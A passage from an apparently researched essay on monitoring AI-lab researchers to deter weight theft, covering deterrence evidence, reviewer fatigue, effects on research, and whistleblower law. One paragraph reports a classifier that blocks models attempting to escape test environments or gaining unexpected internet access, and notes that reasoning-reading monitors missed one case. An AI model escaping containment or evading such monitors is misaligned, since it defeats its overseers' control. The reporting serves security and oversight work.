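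People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that many such misses came from answering too quickly, and that people caught far more of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

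The detector in the example lab would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real theft, so reviewers would see thefts about one-tenth as often as Wolfe's volunteers saw tools in the hardest version. Reviewing a notebook is a different and slower task, so the 30 percent figure doesn't apply directly, but reviewers may still miss some of the thefts they watch.

A related problem is alert fatigue, the decline in attention when alarms are frequent and almost never real. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022), and the analysts attributed most of their false alarms to legitimate activity that had correctly matched a rule. An AI lab would have many such alarms because ordinary debugging can look like theft. Analysts who have closed hundreds of them may well close the next one without checking it properly.

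Ignoring alarms can lead to serious losses. In 2013, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target. The company's security software raised several alarms while the criminals were installing their tools, but a US Senate committee's staff report concluded that Target appeared to have failed to respond to them.

A lab can give reviewers short shifts, let them reopen recent decisions and limit the number of alarms each person handles. It can also test them without warning by including some sessions from staged attacks. RAND's SL3 includes hiring outside experts to attack the lab with an employee's credentials, and their sessions could be used for this. The tests would give reviewers something to find and show the lab how often they find it. If they caught 12 of 20 planted thefts, the lab would multiply the chances in the sampling table by roughly 0.6.

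### Reviewers who understand the research

A reviewer also has to know what normal model research looks like. Suppose a recording shows Alice converting a checkpoint to 4 bits per weight and saving half its layers to another disk. A security analyst might suspect that she is shrinking the model to steal it. A researcher would know that people often do this to fit a model on fewer chips, and would ask whether her experiment needed those layers. A reviewer without that knowledge will either raise too many alarms or accept any explanation that sounds technical.

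The lab could have its researchers review the recordings. If all 200 spent ten hours a year on it, they could cover the random 1 percent sample without hiring anyone. But they would be judging colleagues and friends, and each would see work from outside their own team.

A skilled reviewer is therefore also a security risk. In its later report on protecting AI companies' research ideas, RAND notes that these ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Session recordings collect many of them in one place. A reviewer who watches 1,500 hours a year could learn which experiments failed, which training settings worked and what several teams plan to try next. They could take much of that knowledge to a competitor without copying any files.

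Reviewers should have to meet at least the same standards as the people they watch. RAND's SL3 calls for employees with access to weights or sensitive systems to undergo extensive screening every six months, and a review tool full of research recordings is surely a sensitive system. The lab can also limit each reviewer to a few projects, show them a summary before the full recording, and log what they open. The limits on access make it harder to notice patterns across teams, so a few people will still need broader access.

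### Reviewing before an action takes effect

Review can prevent a theft only if it happens before the data leaves. Copying 250 GB out may take only half an hour, so even good reviewers will be too late if they watch the recording the next day.

At SL4, RAND's time-buffered review holds a change to the weight interface for 24 hours before it takes effect, so that several people have a chance to see and block it. This suits code that changes rarely, affects every user and can usually wait a day.

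A 24-hour delay on each notebook cell would be unworkable. If Alice runs 40 cells, each based on the result of the last, an afternoon's work would take 40 days. RAND applies the delay to the interface, not to researchers' sessions. Its SL3 rule requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they run. That rule sets no fixed waiting period, but it could slow notebook work almost as badly if the lab counted every cell as a sensitive action.

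A lab could instead let researchers compute freely and review only what they want to send out. Small charts could be released automatically, while larger files waited for approval. If 2 percent of the example lab's sessions produced an approval request and each request took 15 minutes to check, reviewing would take 500 hours a year, or a third of one person's time. That is much less time than watching a random 1 percent of sessions would take, and it covers every large transfer that goes through the approved route. Reviewers would still have to be available when researchers needed them.

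Software can make the fastest decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its past incidents, the new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, including in the case missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards.

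Ending the task is more disruptive when a researcher is working than when a model is being tested. If every alarm ended the task, each of the example lab's 1,000 or so false alarms a year would erase whatever the researcher had in memory. It would be better to hold the outgoing file and leave the notebook kernel running.

Every prior-approval system also needs a plan for emergencies, such as a training run that fails when no reviewer is awake. The simplest option is an emergency account that skips the review. RAND is particularly concerned about this "break glass" access because it bypasses many other defences and is sometimes held by legal or administrative staff who know little about security. Paying a reviewer to be on call costs more but keeps the review in place.

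## Whether being recorded deters misconduct

Recording could deter thefts even in sessions that nobody reviews, if would-be thieves expect the lab to catch them. RAND wants labs at SL3 to tell employees that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights, in order "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". "Nonaligned" presumably means that their goals conflict with the lab's.

RAND suggests that the lab could reinforce monitoring by warning staff that it will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files or systems, even through negligence, and having them sign a statement about this. RAND says signing appears to make people more aware of the rules and more likely to follow them. It cites no study for this or for the deterrent effect of monitoring, so the evidence has to come from other workplaces.

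### When the threat outweighs the gain

Like the audit games above, deterrence theory treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the possible punishment. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, and the economist Gary Becker expressed it mathematically in 1968. The threat of punishment deters through its certainty (how likely the punishment is), severity (how harsh it is) and speed (how soon it follows the offence).

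Suppose a theft would bring a researcher a gain *G* if it succeeded and a loss *L* if the lab caught them, and *p* is the chance that the lab does. The theft is a bad bet when the expected gain is smaller than the expected penalty:

```
(1 − p) × G < p × L       which is the same as       p > G ÷ (G + L)
```

Suppose a researcher is offered $100,000 for a checkpoint and values their job, career and freedom at $1 million. They should refuse whenever *p* is above 100,000 ÷ 1,100,000, or about 9 percent.

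Deterrence depends on the researcher's own estimate of *p*. The lab's real chance of catching a thief affects the decision only if the researcher has some idea of it.

| Situation | Researcher's estimate of *p* | Expected result of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| The lab secretly records every session | 0% | +$100,000 |
| The lab announces the recording, but staff think almost nobody looks at it | 0.5% | +$94,500 |
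| The same, with twice the penalty | 0.5% | +$89,500 |
| Staff have seen the lab question unusual transfers within hours | 20% | −$120,000 |
| Staff believe the lab does this, but its recorder is broken | 20% | −$120,000 |

In the first three rows, the theft still looks worthwhile to the researcher even though the recorder works perfectly. An estimate of 0.5 percent for the chance of being caught would be about right if the lab reviews a random 1 percent of sessions and its reviewers recognise half the thefts they watch. To deter this researcher through severity alone, the lab would have to make the penalty about 20 times as large, which is hardly possible for someone who already stands to lose their career and freedom.

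Few people calculate like this, but research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that there is much stronger evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters crime than that harsher punishment does.

The first row also shows a drawback of the hidden monitoring that RAND recommends at SL4, which may catch a thief but can't deter one who doesn't suspect it exists. A lab could get some of both benefits by telling staff that it has hidden monitoring without describing it. The same goes for honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened. RAND includes them at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

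### A same-day warning in a hospital

The closest evidence concerns snooping in hospital records. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre whose software flagged 444 staff between January and July 2018 for opening the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

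Only four of the people who got the email (2 percent) made another improper access before the end of July, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40 percent). Those 90 made 326 further improper accesses between them, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the emails had this effect without any visible punishment.

The software monitored both groups throughout, yet 444 people snooped and 90 of them kept doing it. The email added proof, within hours, that someone had noticed. A lab that records everything may therefore deter very little misconduct if its recordings never lead to a question or a message.

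The article calls the trial nonrandomized but also says that the centre chose the recipients at random. Its methods section describes an unrelated test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The gap between 2 and 40 percent is too large for small flaws to explain, but it comes from one hospital.

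The email may also have worked partly by explaining the rules. In the group without a warning, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses involved the same patient as the first access. That would fit staff checking on a sick relative or friend, which the centre forbids without prior written authorisation but some may have thought harmless. Anyone copying a frontier model out of a lab already knows that it's wrong, so explaining the rules would not deter them.

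The trial also included only people who had already broken the rule, so it can't show how many of their colleagues never snooped because they knew or suspected that the hospital kept a log.

### Petty theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied a much larger sample and a clearer form of dishonesty. It covered 392 restaurants from five US chains that installed a program called Restaurant Guard. The program searches sales records for signs of theft, such as a server taking a customer's cash and then canceling the sale, and sends managers a weekly report naming the suspected servers. It reports only cases so blatant that the server could hardly defend them.

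The restaurants got the program at different times, mostly depending on where the vendor's installation team was that week, so the timing had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change in restaurants that had just installed the program with the change over the same weeks in those still waiting for it. They could also measure theft from before managers knew about the program, because the sales records went back further.

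After installation, the theft that the program could identify fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Almost all of the reduction came from existing staff stealing less. Waiters with a history of theft left more often than others, but seldom within two weeks of a report about them, which suggests that they quit and that managers rarely fired them.

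Weekly revenue rose by $2,975 (about 7 percent), more than 100 times the measured fall in theft. The program may have stopped a lot of theft that it couldn't identify. Or servers who could no longer steal as much may have put more effort into selling, since higher bills bring higher tips. The later journal version, by Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), also considers whether staff felt more fairly treated or sensed that managers were paying more attention in general.

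This is good evidence that monitoring can deter ordinary employees from stealing, but also that much theft can continue under monitoring. Identifiable theft averaged about $108 a week per restaurant, so more than half of it apparently continued in the third month, even though managers received the thieves' names every week.

### False pledges at a call centre

In 2002, Nagin and three colleagues published an earlier experiment at a US telemarketing company. It involved 768 employees who phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers earned more for successful calls, which gave them a reason to report pledges that nobody had made. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check.

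The researchers varied how closely the company seemed to be checking and measured how many false pledges each caller reported. Some callers cheated more when the checking seemed to slacken, as deterrence theory predicts, but a substantial share didn't react at all. Callers' responses were related to how well they thought the company treated them in general.

Recording can deter only people who would otherwise misbehave and who think about the risk of being caught. Most researchers in an AI lab presumably wouldn't steal a checkpoint even if nobody were watching, so recording them wouldn't prevent any thefts.

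### Surveys of office security

Most research on whether employees follow security rules uses questionnaires, and the results are mixed. A 2019 meta-analysis of such studies by Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel found that sanctions reduce rule-breaking overall, and that deterrence theory predicts behaviour better when the rule-breaking is malicious. This is mildly encouraging for a lab worried about theft.

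Another meta-analysis from the same year, by Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot, covered 95 papers. It found that the threat of punishment was a fairly weak predictor of whether people follow security policies, compared with their attitudes, their personal ethics and what they think others expect of them.

Both rely heavily on self-reports. Someone who would sell a model to a foreign government is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire, and few respondents have ever had such an offer. The hospital and restaurant studies are better evidence because they measured what people did.

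### When monitoring makes people behave worse

Some research suggests that monitoring can increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers with a lot of rule-breaking have more reason to monitor.

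They then ran an experiment in which another 200 employees completed a series of tasks. They told half the employees that they would be under electronic surveillance and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The employees who thought they were under surveillance cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues think surveillance weakens people's sense of responsibility. Participants under surveillance were more likely to say that the person overseeing it was responsible for their behaviour. They cheated less if the experimenters treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward, which fits the call-centre result.

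Mellor (2022) reported this work in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, under the headline claim that monitored staff may "even steal more". The finding about stealing comes only from the survey. The experiment measured cheating on a research task, where participants weren't risking their jobs, and the summary by Thiel and colleagues doesn't give the effect size. The work is a reason to be careful about how a lab introduces monitoring, but it is weak evidence that recording would lead researchers to steal weights.

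The result is also compatible with the restaurant study, which Thiel and colleagues acknowledge. In their view, monitoring works when it targets a specific offence and leads to an immediate response. It can backfire in jobs where the employer also has to rely on people's consciences.

Recording in an AI lab could reduce misconduct or increase it. Flagging large outgoing transfers and following up the same day is much like the restaurant program. Keeping a replay of everything a researcher does, for no stated reason, is closer to the surveillance in the experiment. Thiel and colleagues advise employers to let staff help decide what to monitor and to explain what the data is for. They mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 percent.

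### Effects that wear off

A recorder may also deter people at first and then lose its effect. Culverhouse's *Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (2024), from the University of Alabama's business school, describes a study at a Portuguese software company that began monitoring its employees' internet use. The employees spent less time on personal browsing for about a month and then returned to their old habits, probably because they realised that no serious punishment was coming and so lowered their estimate of *p* in the formula.

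The employees also became less willing to help the company in ways their jobs didn't require, such as praising it to outsiders or defending its property. This could harm an AI lab, which relies on its staff's goodwill to learn about colleagues' worrying behaviour.

The effect of monitoring lasted much longer in a study of hand-washing. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) examined hospitals that began electronically tracking whether staff cleaned their hands. The study covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Compliance rose substantially and kept improving for nearly two years before it gradually declined. It rose most in units where staff already took hand-washing seriously.

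Nine units later turned the monitoring off, and their compliance fell below its level before monitoring. In *Monitoring hand hygiene may decrease compliance in the long run without follow-up* (Becker's Hospital Review), Dai suggests that the fear of penalties had replaced caregivers' own motivation, so neither was left when the monitoring stopped, but acknowledges that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

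Washing hands is a routine task that people forget, so this evidence is more relevant to careless handling of weights than to theft. A lab that records sessions for a year and then stops might find that researchers leave more stray copies of checkpoints than they did before.

### From snooping to stealing a model

The offences in these studies were mostly minor, and they were common enough to measure and for staff to learn how likely punishment was. Thefts of model weights are so rare that most researchers at a lab will never see anyone caught. They will have to judge the risk of being caught from smaller signs, such as whether anyone ever asks them about an unusual transfer.

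The hospital's warning emails would be hard to copy, though. The medical centre later confirmed that every access it had flagged was a real violation. But in the example lab, nearly every warning would go to someone innocent, and the average researcher would get about five a year. Asking a neutral question, such as "What was this transfer for?", would still show people that the lab is paying attention and would be less insulting than an accusation, but five questions a year could wear down people who have done nothing wrong.

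The *p* needed to deter a researcher also rises with the money at stake. If a buyer offers $10 million for a checkpoint and the researcher still values the possible loss at $1 million, the lab needs a *p* above 91 percent. Google's detector, which found about a quarter of the test snoopers, would fall far short.

The formula also assumes that a thief who gets caught loses the payment. If the buyer pays in advance and the thief can keep the money, deterrence requires *p* × *L* to be greater than *G*, so even certain detection isn't enough when the gain is larger than the loss. The loss may be small for someone who plans to move to a country that won't extradite them.

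Ding and Lee both copied files even though their employers logged file transfers, and Lee made his last tape after signing a form that accepted the monitoring. If his tapes were backups, as he said, he may not have thought he was doing anything wrong. Cases like these show that monitoring doesn't deter everyone, but we can't use them to estimate how many people it has deterred, because people who decide against a theft don't end up in court for it.

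### Which insiders would think twice

Recording most plausibly deters opportunists, such as a researcher who is about to join a rival and wants to keep a checkpoint they worked on, or someone who is curious about another team's model. These people have a career to lose and fairly little to gain, and many haven't planned anything. They are the closest match to the hospital staff and the restaurant servers.

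Recording with quick feedback should also reduce violations by people who mean no harm, who RAND believes account for a large portion of insider risk. Someone who makes an extra copy of a checkpoint because the approved process is slow would probably stop after one message about it.

Someone who would sell weights for money may also be deterred, depending on the price. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests for employees. It notes that some forms of testing have deterred misconduct, though it is unclear how well the tests predict who will offend. If the tests include staged bribes, anyone offered a real bribe has to consider that it might be a test.

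Deterrence fails when people don't realise that they are committing an offence. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to work for anyone and can disguise a bribe as something legitimate, such as payment for trying out a new product. An employee who believes this sees no reason to fear a penalty. Training people to recognise such approaches, which is also part of SL3, would help more than recording their sessions.

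Ideology weakens deterrence because the person acts for a cause rather than money and may accept punishment for it. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America. She spied from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. A recruiter targeting an AI lab could tell an employee who dislikes the company's secrecy that a leak would make it more transparent, and would use a different argument with an employee who wants AI progress to slow down.

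A coerced researcher compares the consequences of getting caught with the harm threatened for refusing. Suppose someone threatens a researcher's family, and the researcher would regard that harm as equal to losing $5 million. Getting caught would cost the researcher $1 million. Even if the researcher were certain that the lab would catch them, stealing would seem better than refusing.

A recording can strengthen a blackmailer's threat. RAND describes adversaries who persuade someone to do a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report them unless they do more. The threat is more convincing if the employee knows that the lab has a record of the first copy. A lab could weaken the threat by promising leniency to anyone who comes forward early, but that fits badly with RAND's suggestion to announce aggressive prosecution even for negligence, which gives employees a good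 reason to hide honest mistakes.

Some states also train agents before they apply for sensitive jobs. Such an agent would expect monitoring from the first day and would probably have accepted the risk already, so telling them about the recorder would mainly warn them to be careful.

Outsiders who use a stolen account don't have a job at the lab to lose. In a 2014 study of how intruders react to warnings, David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for them to break into and displayed a warning banner on some. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or break in less often. A notice like the one tlog prints at the start of a session might therefore have a small effect even on people it wasn't written for.

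Recording probably changes how determined thieves steal more than whether they steal. Someone who knows about the recorder may take less at a time, wait longer between attempts and stay closer to their normal work. This helps a lab that also caps how much data can leave, because it slows the theft further. In a lab without a cap, the thief can still take the whole model, and the recording may contain fewer clues for investigators.

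None of these studies involved model weights. A lab would struggle to measure directly whether recording deters weight theft, because it would have to count thefts that people decided not to attempt. But it could repeat the hospital trial with a common minor problem, such as researchers forgetting to delete working copies of checkpoints. The lab could send a same-day message to a random half of the people who leave a copy behind and compare how often each half leaves another. The result would help the lab address carelessness but would be a poor guide to how a spy would behave.

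## Effects on researchers: stress, caution and dissent

Nearly all the researchers a lab records are honest, and recording could change which experiments they try, where they do their work and whether they speak up about a dangerous model.

### Dropped probes and hidden mistakes

Suppose Alice has a hunch that one layer of a checkpoint stores dates in an odd way. Testing it would take ten minutes and probably come to nothing. She would try it if nobody were watching, but she may not bother if she imagines a reviewer wondering why she wasted the time. If recording led each of the example lab's 200 researchers to skip one such probe a week, and one probe in 50 would have turned up something useful, the lab would lose about 200 findings a year, and the loss would not appear in its logs.

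Researchers may also become less willing to make mistakes where others can see them. Notebooks are useful because people can run rough code and fix it as they go, but someone who expects others to review the session may polish the code elsewhere first. A record with few errors can therefore be misleading. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found higher recorded rates of medication errors in units with more approachable managers, probably because nurses there were more willing to report them.

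Some work would move out of the recorded environment. A researcher might test an idea on a small public model instead of the lab's own. Fewer people would then have frontier weights open, which is good for security, but results from a small model may not hold for a large one. If people instead kept checkpoints on unrecorded disks for convenience, the lab would be worse off than it was without recording. Some researchers might leave, since skilled AI researchers can usually find another job quickly.

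Access controls cause a different problem, delay. If each of the lab's 100,000 yearly sessions began with a ten-minute wait for approval, researchers would lose nearly 17,000 hours a year, about the working time of nine people. Recording alone takes almost no time, as NERSC's 0.6 percent slowdown suggests. Faster approval will solve the problem if Alice drops her experiment because of the wait, but not if she drops it because she is worried about the reviewer. A lab that introduces recording and access controls on the same day will struggle to tell which one is causing trouble.

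### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Psychologists call the computer tracking of employees "electronic performance monitoring", and two meta-analyses have pooled the research on it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

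| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that a random monitored worker was more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference between the groups. For a correlation of 0.11, the figure is 56 percent.

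The two analyses differ less on satisfaction and performance than they appear to in the table, because the first's margins of error just about include the second's results. Ravid and colleagues published a larger version in 2023, with 94 samples and 23,461 people. It again found more stress under monitoring and no evidence of better performance.

The 2020 version also compared the reasons employers gave for monitoring. Monitoring for safety or administration had almost no relationship with workers' attitudes (0.05). Attitudes were more negative when the purpose was to judge performance (−0.20) or when employers gave no reason (−0.27), although that last figure comes from only three samples and could be due to chance. Stress was about the same whatever the reason. A lab that explains well why it records sessions may therefore reduce resentment among researchers, but it probably won't reduce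 their stress.

Siegel and colleagues point out that even the field studies were concentrated in call centres, where work is highly standardised. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The finding on stress may well apply to AI labs, since it held for several kinds of monitoring. The finding on performance is much less relevant, because counting completed tasks doesn't measure an interpretability researcher's willingness to try a strange idea.

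In a 1979 experiment, the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked students to make paper collages. Those who expected experts to judge their work generally made less creative collages. The experiment tested the effect of expecting to be judged, and session recording may or may not create that expectation.

### Curtains in a phone factory

The best evidence that privacy helps people experiment comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of a mobile phone factory in China that was then the second largest in the world. Observers took jobs on the production lines and found that workers had developed faster ways to assemble phones. The workers switched back to the official method when a manager came near because hiding an improvement was easier than explaining it. They even posted lookouts, which took time they could have spent making phones.

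Bernstein then had curtains put up around a few of the lines, so that workers could still see their teammates but managers couldn't easily see in. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent over five months, according to his later article in *Harvard Business Review*. The factory still counted the finished phones, so only the workers' methods became private. Researchers would have similar privacy in a lab that reviewed only what they sent out.

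The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to an AI lab. A better way to fit a part is useful thousands of times a day on an assembly line, while most odd probes of a model turn up nothing useful. The factory also expected everyone to follow one official method, which no AI lab does. Its managers were standing a few metres away, whereas hardly anyone watches a session recording. The study is good evidence that close observation can suppress useful experiments, but a lab can't use it to estimate how many it would lose.

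### Wikipedia reading after June 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid legitimate activity because someone may be watching. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a US government online surveillance programme. Penney's *Chilling Effects* examined whether people read less about sensitive topics on Wikipedia afterwards.

Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched the US Department of Homeland Security's list of terms related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". To check that readers would consider these topics sensitive, he asked 415 people questions such as whether they would delete their browser history after looking one up. According to *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, he then fitted one trend line to the monthly page views before June 2013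 and another to those afterwards, and measured the gap between the lines at that point. Views dropped immediately by more than 30 percent. An earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms had found a drop of only 5 percent.

The Signpost's reviewer noted that Penney counted only views from desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. That shift would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop, and Penney ran the same analysis on all of Wikipedia to check for a general fall in traffic. Motherboard's *Snowden’s Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* raises, in general terms, the harder objection that many other things affect what people read. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway. The study is decent evidence of a chilling effect, but the 30 percent figure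 is shaky.

Something similar could happen in safety research, where people have to type prompts that look terrible out of context. If Alice wants to know whether a checkpoint would help someone make a nerve agent, she has to ask it. Her job explains the question, so she should be less deterred than a Wikipedia reader, although she could also be more cautious because her reviewer knows her name and works for the same company.

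### Scientists and weapons laboratories

No published trial seems to have measured how session recording affects scientists or programmers. The closest parallel is at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, where the Energy Department introduced lie-detector tests after the Wen Ho Lee case, despite many scientists' objections. In 2002, a National Research Council panel concluded that the tests weren't accurate enough for screening staff. It warned that agencies could lose skilled people who were wrongly suspected or feared they would be. That year, a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, reported that the department's policies risked undermining both its security and its science.

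A lie-detector test is much more unpleasant than background recording. The laboratories also tightened several rules at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of monitoring. Weapons scientists have few other places to do their work, but an AI researcher who dislikes the rules can join a competitor, so a lab that records far more than its rivals might lose more people than Los Alamos did.

### Keystroke tracking at Meta

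In April 2026, Meta announced a much more intrusive kind of recording, the Model Capability Initiative, which captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' computers. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a spokesperson promised that Meta wouldn't use the data for performance assessments or any purpose other than training.

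Staff asked how Meta would avoid collecting their health and financial details, since the tool also ran on Gmail. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, advised worried employees not to check personal email at work and told them they could not opt out. TNW (2026) reported that employees left protest flyers in meeting rooms and restrooms at several US offices in May. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme.

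In June, Meta let people pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. It later suspended the programme after an engineer found that the collected data was accessible across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The suspension was still in place in September, and Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

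In a separate dispute over Meta's use of monitoring data, 26 employees sued the company in July (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). They allege that Meta used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose people for layoffs, and that this hurt those on medical or parental leave. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions and that the claims have no merit. A judge refused to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Employee monitoring vs listening* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

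Meta's experience shows that technical staff will organise against recording they consider unjustified. But it is a poor guide to how they would react to a recorder that protects weights, because many Meta employees feared they were training their own replacements and the tool covered ordinary office work. The reporting also does not measure whether the tool led anyone to do worse research or leave.

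### When the logs identify a whistleblower

Recording poses a special problem for staff who think their lab is hiding a danger. Suppose Alice runs 20 questions about pathogens on a checkpoint and gets detailed, dangerous answers to seven. Her managers have told the public that the model can't give such answers. She reports the result through an anonymous channel and includes the numbers, because a vague warning would be easy to dismiss.

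Anyone who can search the session recordings could identify her in minutes. Of the lab's 100,000 sessions that year, perhaps 300 opened that checkpoint, 12 included questions about pathogens, and one contained those 20 questions. Giving better evidence makes her easier to identify. Colleagues who realise this might not run the test at all, and the lab's leaders would lose a warning that they also needed.

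The same recording could also protect the researcher. If managers claimed she had invented the result, a log they couldn't alter would prove that she ran the test and got those answers. Without it, she might feel she had to take copies of files home, which would look like theft. The danger depends mainly on who can search the recordings and for what purpose.

### SB 53 and comparable laws

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees who report either a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level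 help with creating a biological weapon, so Alice's finding could qualify.

California's statute, reproduced on FindLaw, bans retaliation against employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. It doesn't list journalists or the public among the protected recipients. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

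These protections may not cover Alice. They apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this group unclearly defined, and someone who usually debugs training runs might fall outside it. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Other California law protects employees in general, but only when they report a suspected violation of a law or regulation, and a dangerous model may not involve one.

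SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel but doesn't stop a company from searching its own logs to find out who used it. Detailed recordings could also weaken a retaliation claim. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. With a year of recordings, it could probably find a violation, such as a forgotten copy of a checkpoint. A court would then ask whether the company had punished other people for the same mistake.

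European law covers more people and deals more directly with how they get evidence. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and has applied to violations of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, although some countries may lag behind, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU's AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. Under the directive, whistleblowers aren't liable for how they obtained information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. A US federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't permit anyone to copy model weights.

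The US has no federal whistleblower statute specifically for AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue for one, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that it could still leave out outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

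### What the law lets employers record

US employers have wide freedom to record staff on company machines. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on worker surveillance and that states require at most a general notice. New York, for example, requires employers who monitor email, internet use or phone calls to tell new staff in writing, get an acknowledgement and display a notice. Ajunwa slightly overstates employers' freedom, because federal labour law restricts spying on employees who organise together, and California's privacy law lets employees of larger companies request the personal data held on them.

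In Europe, an employer also has to show that the recording is proportionate. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (European Court of Human Rights, 2017). A company had fired an engineer for personal use of the internet after recording his messages on an account he had opened for customer enquiries. Some were intimate messages to his fiancée and brother. The court ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

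The court said national judges should ask whether the employer gave notice, how much it recorded, why it needed to, whether something less intrusive would have worked, what it did with the results and what safeguards it had. Reading the content of messages requires a stronger reason than logging that someone sent them. By that standard, an AI lab could easily justify logging who opened which checkpoint and how much data they transferred out, but would have a harder time justifying constant screen recording that also captured private messages.

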